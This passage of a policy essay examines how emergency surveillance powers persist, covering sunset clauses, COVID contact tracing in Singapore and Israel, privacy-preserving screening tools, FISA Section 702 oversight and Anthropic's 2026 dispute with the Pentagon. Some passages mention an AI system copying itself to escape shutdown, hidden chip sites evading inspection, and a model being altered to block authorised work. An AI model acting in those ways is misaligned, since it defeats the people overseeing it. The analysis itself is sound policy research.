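Lührmann and Rooney measure whether democracy declines, not whether particular powers survive. The best-known theory about their survival is the economic historian Robert Higgs's ratchet theory, named after a toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argues that the American government grew during each major crisis of the twentieth century and shrank afterwards, but remained larger than it would have been without the crisis. Higgs attributes this partly to the officials and businesses that benefit from new programmes, and partly to a change in what citizens regard as normal.

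Emergency powers can lie dormant after an emergency and later be used for another purpose. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control commerce with Germany and its allies. In March 1933, long after the war, President Franklin Roosevelt used it to close every bank in the United States.

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject the ratchet as an account of civil liberties, arguing that its supporters have not identified a mechanism that would make restrictions accumulate without being reversed. Inertia could protect liberties as easily as restrictions, and once a crisis passes, people burdened by a law have strong reason to organise against it. They also argue that if each crisis permanently reduced liberty, Americans would have much less of it than they had a century ago, and they do not. They add that a measure may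 survive because it works, since the law before a crisis was not necessarily the best one and a government can learn from an attack.

The historical argument is weaker than it looks. Even if each crisis left some lasting restrictions, liberty could have grown overall because court rulings and social movements expanded it faster than crises reduced it. The argument about learning is stronger. Britain's permanent terrorism law gave judges a role in decisions that ministers used to make, and few people would want to abolish airport security just because it began as a response to hijackings.

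Part of the disagreement disappears if we separate open coercion from administrative capacity. Congress repealed the Sedition Act of 1918, which punished criticism of the government, within three years, but it kept the Espionage Act of 1917. Wartime agencies and taxes have often survived too. Mass detention creates visible victims and is expensive to continue, while a database costs little to keep and its subjects may not know it exists.

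The cases in Britain and France fall between the two theories, since both countries kept some of their crisis measures and dropped others. Higgs's theory probably fits monitoring better, because most of the cost comes at the start. Once a company has built software to scan every conversation and the police have built an office to receive the reports, continuing costs little and stopping means dismissing staff. But this is an argument from incentives, and the American call-records programme is a counterexample because it ended.

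### What sunset clauses achieve

A sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, is the usual safeguard against temporary powers becoming permanent. In *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* (Good Authority, 2020), legal scholar Chrystie Swiney reviewed the pandemic orders of nearly 60 democracies and found that more than 90% of the governments had included a sunset clause. Most of the clauses set limits of between 15 days and three months, but the full range ran from seven days in New Zealand to two years in the United Kingdom.

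Nearly all the governments had extended their orders by June 2020, and New Zealand had done so at least seven times. The virus was still spreading, so these extensions do not show that the sunset clauses failed. Most restrictions later ended, but this does not prove that the clauses worked, because governments might have lifted the restrictions anyway. Too few governments lacked a sunset clause for a comparison with those that had one to show whether the clauses made a difference.

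The longer-running powers give a better idea of what the clauses do:

| Power | First time limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| UK terrorism powers, 1974 | Six months | Parliament renewed them for about 25 years, then passed permanent law |
| French counter-terrorism powers, 2017 | About three years | Parliament extended them once, then made them permanent |
| EU message scanning, 2021 | Three years | Extended once, lapsed in April 2026, returned in July |
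| UK 28-day detention, 2006 | One year | Ministers let it lapse in 2011 |
| UK coronavirus powers, 2020 | Two years, for most | Most ended by March 2022 |

A sunset clause forces a legislature to vote if it wants to keep a power, which gives opponents a chance to bargain but does not guarantee that the power will end. Members of the European Parliament got encrypted messages excluded from the EU's scanning law because the governments needed their agreement to bring it back. If the law had been permanent, the governments could have refused to reopen the subject.

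A deadline can also make a power easier to pass. A legislator who would reject a permanent scanning law may accept a three-year trial, expecting a real choice at the end. But by then, ending the trial means switching off a working system, and supporters can describe its expiry as a dangerous gap, as the EU's governments did in 2026.

Legislators also take a greater political risk by letting a power lapse than by renewing it. They will be blamed if an attack follows the lapse, whether or not the power would have helped, while the harm from renewing a useless power is hard to show. Renewal votes on surveillance that agencies use every day therefore tend to succeed, as they did for Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

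If a legislature has a 90% chance of renewing a power each year, the power has only a 7% chance of surviving 25 votes. At 97%, the chance is 47%, and at 99% it is 78%. These figures assume the votes are independent, but in practice each renewal makes the next one more routine. A yearly vote therefore limits a power only if the legislature is reasonably likely to reject renewal.

### When the danger has no end

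A monitoring law that lasts "until the danger has passed" would never expire if the danger came from published knowledge. Wars end and epidemics usually subside, but if a published AI model can help an untrained person make a dangerous virus, people will keep copies of it, and no government can recall them all. The same is true of a published laboratory method.

Loss of control over AI looks more like a conventional emergency, because operators can shut a system down and the damage can stop. But if the system could have copied itself to other computers, officials might never be certain that no copy remained. They would need to decide in advance what evidence would be enough to declare the emergency over, or suspicion could prolong it for years.

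Calling a power temporary misrepresents what the government is asking for when the danger has no end. A government that expects to monitor AI use for decades should ask for a permanent limit on privacy and justify it as one. Legislators would then have to weigh how 30 years of monitoring would affect people's rights, rather than renewing the power one year at a time.

Some measures can reasonably be permanent. Screening DNA orders would remain useful for as long as people can misuse synthetic DNA, and it intrudes so little that it does not need to be temporary. If a government made the requirement expire every year, suppliers would have less reason to invest in good software, and an attacker could wait for a gap. Scanning everyone's AI conversations is different, since some legislators tolerate it in large part because they expect it to stop.

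The need for a particular measure can end even if the danger remains. Better vaccines and cleaner indoor air could make an engineered virus much less deadly, and reliable DNA screening could make it harder to produce. A government that scanned conversations because these defences were not ready could name them in the law and publish its progress towards them. Officials could then measure that progress instead of relying only on the threat, which they can describe as serious every year.

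## How collected data is put to new uses, and technical limits on that

Data collected under a monitoring power can remain available for other purposes after the power expires. Function creep is the use of data or powers for purposes other than the one that justified them. The COVID-19 pandemic allows an unusually direct comparison because many governments built very different tools for the same task, finding people who had been close to somebody infectious.

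### Singapore's assurance

Singapore released an app called TraceTogether in March 2020. It used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby, and the government later offered a small token that did the same. The encrypted records stayed on the phone or token for 25 days, unless the user tested positive and gave them to contact tracers. In June, the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, said the data were "only used for contact tracing", the South China Morning Post reported.

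The assurance about TraceTogether data turned out to be wrong. On 4 January 2021, a junior minister told parliament in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (Tan, 2021) that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. The Criminal Procedure Code lets them order anyone to produce data, and nobody had exempted TraceTogether. The next day, in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, Balakrishnan (2021) said he had "not thought of" the code when he gave the assurance. Police had already used the data in a murder investigation, according to Fortune (2021). By the time of Tan's reply, 78% of residents were taking part in TraceTogether.

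The opposition Workers' Party (2021) asked why nobody in government had corrected the assurance, which several ministers had given since mid-2020. If Balakrishnan forgot about the code, function creep can happen without bad faith. An old, general police power covered the new data from the first day, and a minister's assurance could not override it.

In February, Parliament passed a law that limited official use of the data to contact tracing and seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping, according to *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), a summary by Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI. The limits overrode every other law, and an official who broke them could go to prison for up to two years. The government also had to delete the data once the pandemic was over. MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) reports that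 it had done so by 1 February 2024, except for data from one murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely in case somebody challenges the outcome.

The law gave users more protection than they actually had in 2020, but less than the minister had promised. Most users had joined before they knew that their protection fell short of that promise.

### Israel's security service

Israel traced COVID-19 infections with data it already had. A 2002 law lets the prime minister require telephone and internet companies to pass metadata (traffic and location data) to the Shin Bet, the domestic security service. The service's director at the time later said "we tried to pass it under the radar screen", according to about:intel. *The Collapsed Bridge Loan* (Cahane, 2021) reports that the public learned of the resulting database, known as "the Tool", only in 2020, after the tracing had begun.

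The first uses, in early March 2020, had no legal basis. The Israeli government issued emergency regulations a week later. In April, the Supreme Court ruled that the programme needed explicit legislation (Chachko, 2020, *The Israeli Supreme Court Checks COVID-19 Electronic Surveillance*), and the Knesset passed a temporary law in July. The health ministry sent the Shin Bet a patient's details, and the service returned the patient's movements over the previous 14 days and the names of people who had been within two metres of the patient for at least 15 minutes. Those people then received a text message ordering them to quarantine.

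The Israeli State Comptroller's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies* reports that the Shin Bet had located 499,577 contacts by early August 2020, of whom 17,719, or about 3.5%, tested positive. About 24% of the contacts whom patients named in interviews tested positive. This comparison favors interviews, because patients readily name the people they live with, who are the most likely to catch the virus. The Shin Bet's share later reached 7.3% by the health ministry's count, which adjusted for family members and duplicates.

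The Tool found many infected people, equal to almost 30% of all the patients whose details the ministry had sent. But it also sent about 480,000 contacts into quarantine who never tested positive, counting some people more than once. Many had not been close to a patient. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) reports that officials judged about 40% of the messages they examined to be unjustified, because the Tool could mistake people on different floors of a building for close contacts.

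In March 2021, the Supreme Court ruled six to one that the government must limit the Tool to patients who refused to say where they had been or whom they had met. The judges criticised the government for renewing its authorisations without considering vaccines or the growing number of human tracers. In the *Verfassungsblog* analysis, Tamar Hostovsky Brandes adds that officials had little reason to develop a less intrusive alternative because they already had the Tool. The law expired in July. That November, the government revived the tracking for the Omicron variant. The court allowed it, but it ended after five days because too few legislators supported it.

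The Shin Bet also used phone tracking during clashes at the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem in May 2021, when it texted hundreds of Palestinians in the area, accusing them of violence and warning that they would be held accountable. In *Threatening Messages from the Shin Bet to Arab Citizens and Residents* (2024), the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) objects that the service picked recipients by ethnicity as well as location, and that such messages deter lawful protest and worship. The Independent reported that the state admitted "several specific flaws" in how the service had sent the messages but defended the technology as proportionate. The Supreme Court dismissed ACRI's petition in April 2024, after the state said it had learned its lessons.

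The Shin Bet had the data regardless of the pandemic, so the pandemic did not cause this. Both uses were possible because the law lets the service collect everyone's metadata for broad purposes, and its own director can approve new searches without a judge.

### Exposure notification

Apple and Google announced a different design in April 2020 and built it into the software of iPhones and Android phones. *Exposure Notification*, as they called it, works in four steps, which *Blockchain-Based Digital Contact Tracing Apps for COVID-19 Pandemic Management* describes:

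1. Each phone broadcasts a random code, which changes every 10 to 20 minutes, and stores the codes it receives from phones nearby.
2. A user who tests positive can choose to report this through the app, which makes that phone's recent codes available to other phones.
3. Every other phone compares those codes with the ones it has stored.
4. If a phone finds a match that was close and long enough, it warns its owner.

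Under the digital COVID-19 exposure notification system used in Washington State, no health official or company receives a list of who met whom. Twenty-eight US states and at least 38 countries adopted the system, according to *Evaluation of the effectiveness of Washington State’s digital COVID-19 exposure notification system*.

*Adoption of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* describes two problems that this privacy caused. The app did not tell users where or exactly when the exposure had happened, so they could not judge how serious it was, and officials could not see where the virus was spreading. Singapore turned the system down for this reason. In MFA's *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Skype Interview* (2020), the minister explained that human tracers needed to know when, where and from whom a person had caught the virus to find carriers without symptoms.

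Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, estimate that contact tracing through the app, despite its privacy-preserving design, prevented about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year, with a plausible range of 4,600 to 13,000 deaths. The "anonymised, aggregated and minimal" data available to them limited their analysis. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) likewise found little data for judging whether American apps worked. This complicates the proportionality test, because a tool that collects very little data is easy to defend as unintrusive but hard to prove effective.

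Nobody can say how many more lives a less private design would have saved, partly because the benefit depends so heavily on how many people use the app. *Individual level analysis of digital proximity tracing for COVID-19 in Belgium* points out that an app can detect an encounter only if both people are running it, so its benefit grows with the square of the share of people who use it. At the peak, 29% of eligible people in England and Wales had contact tracing switched on, enough to cover about 8% of encounters. Singapore's 78% participation would have covered about 61% if everybody who joined kept the app or token working. Privacy evidently did not guarantee high uptake, but Singapore's lead was partly due to compulsion. SecurityWeek's *Singapore Admits Police Can Access Contact-Tracing Data* reports that participation rose after the government decided to require TraceTogether in some places.

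### Promises and designs

In April 2021, the NHS tried to update its app so that users who tested positive could upload a list of venues they had visited. The British government had a good reason for this new use, but the design of the Apple and Google system behind the app did not allow it. The companies blocked the update because they did not let apps that used their system collect location data, Fortune (2021) reported.

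A legislature can change a legal promise about data, or somebody can notice an exception to it, and the change can apply to everything already on file. Data that nobody collected cannot be reused. British detectives could not have obtained a murder suspect's contacts from the NHS app, for example, because no server held them. A later government could order a new kind of collection, but that would cover only what people did from then on.

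Keeping data on phones is not enough by itself to prevent new uses, because it also matters who can read the data. TraceTogether kept data on phones too, but the government could read any records it obtained until it deleted the user's registration from its server. *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (Balakrishnan, 2021) explains that after this deletion, nobody could decrypt the data that user had exchanged with other devices. Police who seized a phone with the Apple and Google system would find random codes, which they could not link to another person without that person's phone.

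Designs can also change. Apple and Google could have approved the NHS update, or built a system that reported every encounter to the police. They used their control to protect privacy, but it is uncomfortable that two companies could overrule an elected government's health service. They had considerable power from the start. TraceTogether did not run reliably on iPhones, and MDDI's *Factsheet* (2020) said Singapore's engineers could not fully solve the problem.

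AI conversations are closer to the Israeli database than to the NHS app, because the company can read them and often stores them. A law passed next year could therefore apply to what people wrote last year. If a scanning law made companies delete everything their software did not flag, a later government would have little to reuse, but it could still order the companies to search future conversations for other kinds of content.

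### Learning one fact and little else

A sniffer dog at an airport can alert a customs officer to explosives in a suitcase without revealing what else is inside. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), Andrew Trask, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues say they want digital systems that work similarly, an approach they call "structured transparency". They argue that new technical tools can control far more precisely who learns what. Ordinarily, a person who wants to prove one fact has to hand over a whole record, which the recipient can copy and use for anything. A recipient who gets only the answer has much less to misuse, so society could have more privacy and more oversight at once. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the tools are "not complete solutions".

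Engineers have built or proposed such tools for all three kinds of input monitoring.

### Matching DNA orders

SecureDNA is a free service that checks DNA orders against a list of hazards without seeing the orders. A simpler system could scramble both the order and the list with the same public formula and compare the results. But anyone could scramble every known gene in the same way and look for matches. SecureDNA therefore uses a secret key, which it divides among several computers called keyservers. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe the process, which in simplified form is:

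1. Software at the DNA supplier cuts the order into short overlapping fragments, most of them 30 or 42 letters long, and converts each one into a number, *h*.
2. It disguises the number by raising it to a random power, *b*, and sends the result to the keyservers.
3. The keyservers jointly raise what they receive to a secret power, *k*, and send it back.
4. The software removes *b*, which leaves *h* to the power *k*, and sends this to the database.
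5. The database contains the hazards in the same form. If it finds a match, it returns an alert or a refusal.

Suppose *h* is 3, *b* is 2 and *k* is 5. The supplier sends 3², or 9. The keyservers return 9⁵, or 59,049, and the supplier takes the square root to get 243, which is 3⁵. The supplier has this result without seeing the 5 or revealing the 3 to the keyservers. Anyone could work backwards from numbers this small, but the real system uses a kind of arithmetic that makes this infeasible.

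Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on real orders totalling 67 million letters of DNA. More than 99% passed, and every gene it refused was closely related to a listed hazard. That is an impressive result for recognising sequences, but the test did not assess the customers, many of whom were presumably studying those viruses legitimately. Authorised laboratories can use a digital certificate to order the hazards they work with.

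An independent review, *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025), found weaknesses outside the core mathematics. The keyservers and the database could not confirm who was contacting them, so an attacker who got a supplier to connect to a corrupted server could evade the query limit and start probing the hazard list. The developers fixed this in version 1.1.0.

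The encryption hides an order from the screening service but not from the supplier, which has to read the sequence to make it. American policy now requires suppliers to keep records, and these may preserve much of what the encryption hides from the screening service.

### Summarising AI conversations

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use its Claude models without having employees read millions of conversations. *Clio* (2024) compares the system to Google Trends, which shows what the public is searching for but not who searched. An AI model first describes what each user wanted, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software then groups similar descriptions and discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. A model summarises each remaining group, another grades the summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy, and analysts see only the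 summaries.

These protections depend on AI models following instructions, not on a mathematical guarantee like the one that hides a DNA order from the keyservers. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) reports that private details can leak despite these protections.

Clio is also poorly suited to finding a lone attacker, because it discards groups of one. But it could reveal that hundreds of people had begun asking how to make a particular virus more contagious, which might justify a closer look at that subject. Clio protects users' privacy from Anthropic's analysts, but the company still has the original conversations, and the police can ask for them.

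### Proving what chips computed

AI developers would resist any inspection that exposed their model weights or training methods to a rival state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reviews several ways for inspectors to check a computation without seeing its contents:

- **Zero-knowledge proofs.** The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of its model and training records, then a mathematical proof that the training followed an agreed rule, such as a limit on the number of operations. Inspectors can check the proof without seeing either the model or the records. Producing one has so far taken far more computing than the calculation itself, which rules it out for the largest training runs.
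- **Confidential computing.** A chip runs the program in a sealed area and signs a statement identifying it. This is much cheaper, but inspectors have to trust the chip's manufacturer.
- **Network taps.** A device records the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can later check a sample under secure conditions.

None of these can show that a developer has no other chips. To check that, inspectors would have to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says they could start immediately, but also warns that several hidden sites with about 5,000 chips each might together complete a large training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assesses only whether such mechanisms are technically feasible and sets aside the legal, commercial and political obstacles, which may well be harder to overcome.

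| | SecureDNA | Clio | Proofs about chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A DNA order and a list of hazards | Users' conversations | Model weights and training records |
| What comes out | Acceptance, alert or refusal | Summaries of large groups of conversations | Whether the training followed the rule |
| What stays hidden | The order, from the service; the list, from suppliers | Individual conversations, from analysts | Weights, data and code, from inspectors |
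| Who must be trusted | The SecureDNA Foundation, the scientists who write the list, and most of the keyservers | Anthropic and its models | Often the maker of the chip or tap, and whoever counted the chips |
| Maturity in 2026 | Running since late 2022 | Built and used by Anthropic | Mostly research |

### Who chooses what to look for

All these techniques limit what a search reveals, but somebody still decides what to search for. SecureDNA is designed so that nobody knows the complete list of hazards, because a public list of the newest threats would help anyone who wanted to make them. A scientist who discovers a new threat can add it to the list without the operators or other contributors finding out what it is.

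The same secrecy would let someone expand the list for another purpose. Suppose officials wanted to know which laboratories were developing a particular drug, and persuaded a contributor to add a fragment of the gene involved. The database would store the fragment as one more scrambled number among millions. A supplier might wonder why a harmless order had triggered an alert, but it could not look up the entry.

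Independent inspectors could reduce this risk by approving each version of the list. SecureDNA already gives suppliers a signed record of the version it used, so they could check that it was approved. Most of the list may not need to be secret. The SecureDNA team told Sherman and colleagues that secrecy was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. Publishing those entries would leave inspectors only a small remainder to examine in private. Doing the same for AI conversations is harder, because a company can retrain a classifier to recognise a new subject, and outsiders could not detect the change from the classifier's description alone.

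Encryption also protects people only until the system finds a match. A vaccine researcher who orders part of a dangerous virus will match the list just as a terrorist would, and American screeners will have to report both. The techniques do not reduce the number of innocent people who match.

A search that barely affects most people could encourage function creep, because legislators have less reason to refuse a second purpose for it, and then a third. A system that privately checks every AI conversation for pathogens could check for drug deals or leaked documents just as privately.

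## Oversight by courts, legislatures and inspectors

If officials start using a pathogen search to look for drug deals, somebody outside the agency has to find out and be able to stop them. Judges, legislators and inspectors share this job, but most of them rely on the agency for information about what it does.

### Which decisions judges will question

Judges seldom reject a government's claim that an emergency exists. Rytter, in the *Nordic Journal of European Law*, attributes this restraint to the government's expertise, its responsibility for public safety, its frequent need to act before it knows much, and the risk that a wrong decision could be disastrous. He thinks judges should examine the emergency measures more strictly than the claim that there is an emergency. He also thinks they should examine procedure, such as whether a detainee had a fair hearing, more strictly than substance.

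Courts have often rejected emergency measures without rejecting the government's claim that there was an emergency. The House of Lords accepted that Britain faced an emergency but ruled against the detention of foreign suspects. During France's 2015 emergency, the Constitutional Council let officials search homes without a judge's approval, but in February 2016 it struck down their power to copy the data on any computer they found. Parliament restored the power that July but required a judge's approval. In 1952, the US Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The majority held that Truman needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had neither, but it did not find that the danger was imaginary.

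Laur (2024), in *The Aporia of Adjudicating Emergencies in Liberal Democracies*, is much less impressed. She compared rulings on terrorism, COVID-19 and other emergencies by the European Court of Human Rights, the US Supreme Court, and France's Constitutional Council and Council of State. Despite the courts' differences, she found common and systematic weaknesses in how they protected rights and the separation of powers. She doubts that stricter review would fix these weaknesses, because she thinks emergency powers exist to protect the social order and that using them against dissenters is normal rather than an abuse. Her finding of shared weaknesses is easier to accept than her explanation, since Rytter's reasons for restraint would lead judges to defer about as much even if they had no wish to protect the social order.

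A crisis can also lower the standard that courts apply when the state has not derogated. In *Khlaifia v. Italy* (2016), the European Court considered an exceptional influx of migrants when it ruled that overcrowded detention on Lampedusa was not inhuman treatment, although the ban on such treatment has no exceptions. Judges who make allowances for a crisis under that ban would probably make them for AI monitoring too, since privacy is a much weaker right.

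In the United States, people who suspect that they are under secret surveillance may not get a hearing. In 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act by five votes to four, because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups behind it could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was certain to do so. Most judicial oversight of Section 702 therefore falls to the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which usually hears only the government's side. By contrast, the European Court did not require the Russian editor in *Roman Zakharov* to prove that his messages had been, or were certain to be, intercepted.

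### A court that approves rules, not targets

The NSA targeted about 89,000 foreigners abroad under Section 702 in 2013 and about 292,000 in 2024. When an American writes to one of them, the agency collects that message too, and the FBI can search part of the collection by the American's name or email address.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the rules for surveillance under Section 702 but does not approve individual targets. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification each year setting out how officials will choose targets, protect Americans' information and search what they collect. The court checks these rules against the statute and the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. It can order changes or approve the certification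 for up to a year. Once the court approves it, the government can direct companies to hand over messages.

The judges rely mainly on the government to learn how officials apply the rules. In 2011, the NSA told the court that it had been collecting messages in a way the judges had not understood when they approved the programme. The court estimated that this brought in tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, and ruled part of the collection unconstitutional. The ruling led the NSA to tighten its rules, but it came only after the agency admitted the problem.

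The court has had less success with the FBI. In 2018, it found the bureau's search rules inadequate after staff ran large numbers of unjustified searches for Americans. Its April 2022 opinion, published a year later, recorded more than 278,000 improper searches. FBI staff had looked up crime victims, people arrested at racial justice protests and suspects in the attack on the Capitol. One analyst searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, but Justice Department reviewers thought only eight of the search terms had strong enough links to foreign influence.

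The court nevertheless kept approving the programme. A refusal would have threatened collection on every foreign target in order to discipline the FBI, so the court's strongest power is poorly suited to the violations it usually finds.

The FBI searched Section 702 data for Americans up to 3.4 million times in the year to November 2021, including about 1.9 million searches to find possible victims of one hacking campaign. Counted by a later method that removes duplicates, the total fell from about 3 million that year to 119,000 in 2022, 57,000 in 2023 and 5,500 in 2024. It fell partly because FBI systems stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default, so staff had to select it. Lawyers also had to approve any batch of 100 or more searches.

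In 2024, Congress wrote several of these changes into law. It also barred the FBI from searching for Americans solely to find evidence of a crime, and ordered the Justice Department to audit every FBI search for an American. The department's inspector general found in 2025 that compliance had improved but that oversight from inside and outside the FBI was still "critical", California Insider reports.

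The published search totals may be too low. Justice Department lawyers discovered in 2024 that an FBI tool let staff filter messages by person without recording this as a search. A member of the House, quoted by California Insider, argued on 10 June 2026 that the FBI did not know how many searches for Americans it had made the year before.

### How Congress let Section 702 lapse

Until 2026, Congress had renewed Section 702 every time it came close to expiring.

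| Date | Decision | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Passed, to the end of 2012 | Created the programme |
| December 2012 | Renewed for five years | None |
| January 2018 | Renewed for six years | FBI needs a court order to read search results in some criminal cases |
| December 2023 | Extended for four months, inside the defence bill | None |
| April 2024 | Renewed for two years | New limits on FBI searches |
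| April 2026 | Extended for 10 days, then for 45 | None |
| 12 June 2026 | Lapsed | |

The FBI obtained none of the new court orders in the first five years after the 2018 reform, although the reform had seemed strong as written.

The main dispute is over a broader rule that would require officials to get a warrant before searching the collection for any American. Supporters argue that the government should not read an American's messages without a judge's approval just because the other person was a foreigner abroad. Officials reply that they have already collected the messages lawfully. They also say they often lack the evidence a warrant requires early in an investigation or when they want to warn the victim of a hack. The House rejected the rule in April 2024 in a 212–212 tie. A law on scanning AI conversations would raise the same question if companies kept the conversations, because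 police could later search for a person by name in data collected to find pathogens.

In April 2026, House leaders failed to pass a renewal of surveillance powers for either five years or the 18 months that President Trump wanted, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). The House then passed a three-year bill by 235 votes to 191. The bill would have increased criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to give written explanations of its searches for Americans, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The Senate declined to take it up, and Congress agreed to another 45-day extension instead, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

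Another extension failed in the House on 11 June, and the law lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Democratic support had collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who worked on mortgages, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. The FBI's worst known abuses were several years old by then, and votes changed mainly because of concern over who would control the power.

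The surveillance continued after the lapse. The court had approved new certifications on 17 March 2026, and the Brennan Center points out that these stay valid until they expire, even though the statute has lapsed. The government can therefore keep collecting until March 2027, and the court can hold a company in contempt if it refuses to comply. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause.

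The Congressional Research Service reports that six days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", authorising surveillance to fill the gap. In April, the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee had asked the government to publish the court's March ruling within 15 days. The ruling was still secret in late June, so the public followed the debate without access to the court's latest findings.

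In November, the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. Michigan Public (2026) reported the government's claim that the programme contributes to over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. This figure suggests that officials use the information a lot, but it doesn't measure how often the information prevents harm. Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress arrived, while Senator Ron Wyden held out for major reforms such as a warrant rule.

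In Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), 27 groups object to putting the renewal of FISA Section 702 in the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass anyway. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the question was still open on 18 November. Congress had not restored the law by 4 December.

The deadline gave reformers a real chance to bargain, but the yearly court approval has so far protected the programme from its consequences. Under a monitoring law for AI that also combined a deadline with yearly court approval, monitoring could continue for most of a year after legislators had withdrawn their consent.

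### Inspectors in Britain and the United States

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge who approves surveillance in advance and inspects it afterwards. Under a 2016 law, a minister signs most of the intelligence agencies' warrants, but they take effect only if the commissioner or another judge on the commissioner's staff agrees. In urgent cases, the judge has three working days to review a warrant that is already in use. If the judge refuses it, the surveillance must end, and the judge can order the agency to destroy what it collected. The commissioner's inspectors also visit the agencies and police forces to examine their records, with advice from a panel of technical experts.

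These powers did not prevent a serious failure at MI5, the domestic intelligence agency. MI5 had stored intercepted data on computer systems without being sure who had copied it or whether staff had deleted it on time. People inside the agency had known of problems for years before it gave the commissioner a full account in 2019. During that time, judges approved warrants on the assumption that MI5 was following the rules. The commissioner called MI5's handling of the data "undoubtedly unlawful" and demanded improvements before approving more warrants. In 2023, the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance ruled that MI5 had broken the law, but it did not cancel the old warrants.

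Unlike the British commissioner, who can stop a warrant, the American Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can only investigate, publish and recommend. Its members can read classified files, and its 2014 report on telephone records helped persuade Congress to end that programme. In 2023, a majority of the board recommended requiring court approval for FBI searches for Americans' communications, but Congress declined to require it.

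In January 2025, President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving one member. The board needs a quorum of three to open investigations or issue reports as a board. A federal judge ruled in May that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling weeks later. The board still had no quorum at the start of 2026. It can regain one only if the president nominates new members and the Senate confirms them, so the government it oversees can keep it inactive by leaving the seats empty.

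In the same year, the FBI's director closed the bureau's internal office for auditing compliance with surveillance rules. An oversight body for AI monitoring would be harder to disable if its members had fixed terms, if only a court could remove them, and if the monitoring had to stop when too few seats were filled. American courts may not allow the restriction on removal for an agency in the executive branch.

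### A supplier that said no

In 2026, the AI company Anthropic tried to impose its own limit on government surveillance. It had supplied its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, on terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025, the Department of Defense asked it to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

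According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

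The government's main argument is that control of the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, put it in a post quoted by WFMD. According to DW, a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance. Thayer (2026) adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the armed forces cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

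Anthropic replied that the word "lawful" offers too little protection, because AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. An analyst might study a few hundred people using these records, but AI could combine them for everyone. Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

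The government used two different laws to apply the label, and two courts reached opposite results.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | The government punished the company for its criticism and gave it no chance to respond first | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to block authorised work |

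The courts differed partly because they asked different questions, much as Rytter's account would predict. Judge Rita Lin in California examined the government's motives and procedure. She noted that the government had stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic kept secret access to Claude after delivery. The majority in Washington deferred to the department's judgement of the risk. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" and called the label "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

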